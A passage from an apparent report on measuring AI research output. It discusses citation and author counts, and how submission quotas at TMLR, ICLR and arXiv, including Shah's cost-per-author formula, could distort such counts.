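Counting distinct authors keeps one person with six papers from being counted as six researchers, but it still includes newcomers who could not have written a paper without AI. Counting only people who submit in more than one year would be stricter, though it would also exclude students who wrote one good paper and moved on.

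Citations show whether other researchers found a paper useful, and they are the hardest of these measures to inflate. But papers from 2026 have few citations so far, and a large increase in AI-written papers would raise citation counts, so an analyst should compare each paper's citations with the average for its year.

### Submission limits

Journals, conferences and arXiv have responded with limits that will affect future counts. TMLR introduced yearly quotas after single-author papers there increased 13-fold in a year. Each author gets two units a year. A solo paper uses one unit, and a paper with more authors uses less of each author's quota, so someone who always has eight co-authors can submit nine papers a year. Reviewers and editors get twice as many units, and desk-rejected papers still count toward the quota.

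Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, derived the rule. The cost to each author of a paper with *a* authors is:

cost = 1 / (1 + 1/2^p + 1/3^p + … + 1/a^p)

TMLR's figures of two and nine papers imply that p is about 0.54. A three-author paper then counts as 0.45 units for each author, so each can submit four a year. Shah shows that adding sham co-authors does not benefit a lead author if p is 1, but can if p is lower. In the model of credit Shah uses, a nine-author paper gives its lead author about 35% of the credit. Nine such papers bring the lead author as much credit as 3.2 solo papers, but the author could have submitted only two alone.

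The quotas will probably reduce the share of solo papers at TMLR, but some of that drop could come from longer author lists. If so, counting solo papers would no longer be a good way to look for low-effort manuscripts, and counting distinct authors would overstate the size of the field.

ICLR's limits for 2027 could have a similar effect. No author may appear on more than 20 submissions, and people who have never published at a major AI conference may submit only one paper unless a qualified reviewer is among the authors. ICLR acknowledges that the second limit gives newcomers a reason to seek a "gift" co-author who did none of the work.

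arXiv's limit matters more for the counts in this field, because so many of them include preprints. Since 1 October 2026, nobody has been able to submit more than two papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. 闻乐 (2026), reporting for the technology outlet QbitAI, writes that arXiv was also receiving more "salami papers", single studies that the authors had cut into several. If the limit persuades those authors to put the pieces back together, arXiv will receive fewer papers without any loss of research.

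The limit had no obvious effect on the total at first. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October. The blogger telescoper (2026) had pointed out that the rule applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns. Solo authors cannot, and their papers are the most likely to disappear from the count or appear months late. Avasthi objects that the volunteer moderators' time, rather than the amount of science done, will now determine how much enters the record each month. If that happens, a flat curve on arXiv would no longer show that research had stopped growing.

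arXiv has also tightened its rules on content. Authors who fail to check AI-generated text can face a one-year ban, for example if they leave invented references in a paper. Tay, a university librarian, notes that the chair of arXiv's computer science section announced this on X and not on a formal arXiv page. After the ban, authors must get each paper accepted at a peer-reviewed venue before posting it. According to Avasthi, arXiv had already announced in autumn 2025 that review articles and position papers would need peer review first. Surveys of explainable AI or mechanistic interpretability may therefore reach arXiv later than they used to, or not at all, which would make survey writing appear to slow down after 2025.
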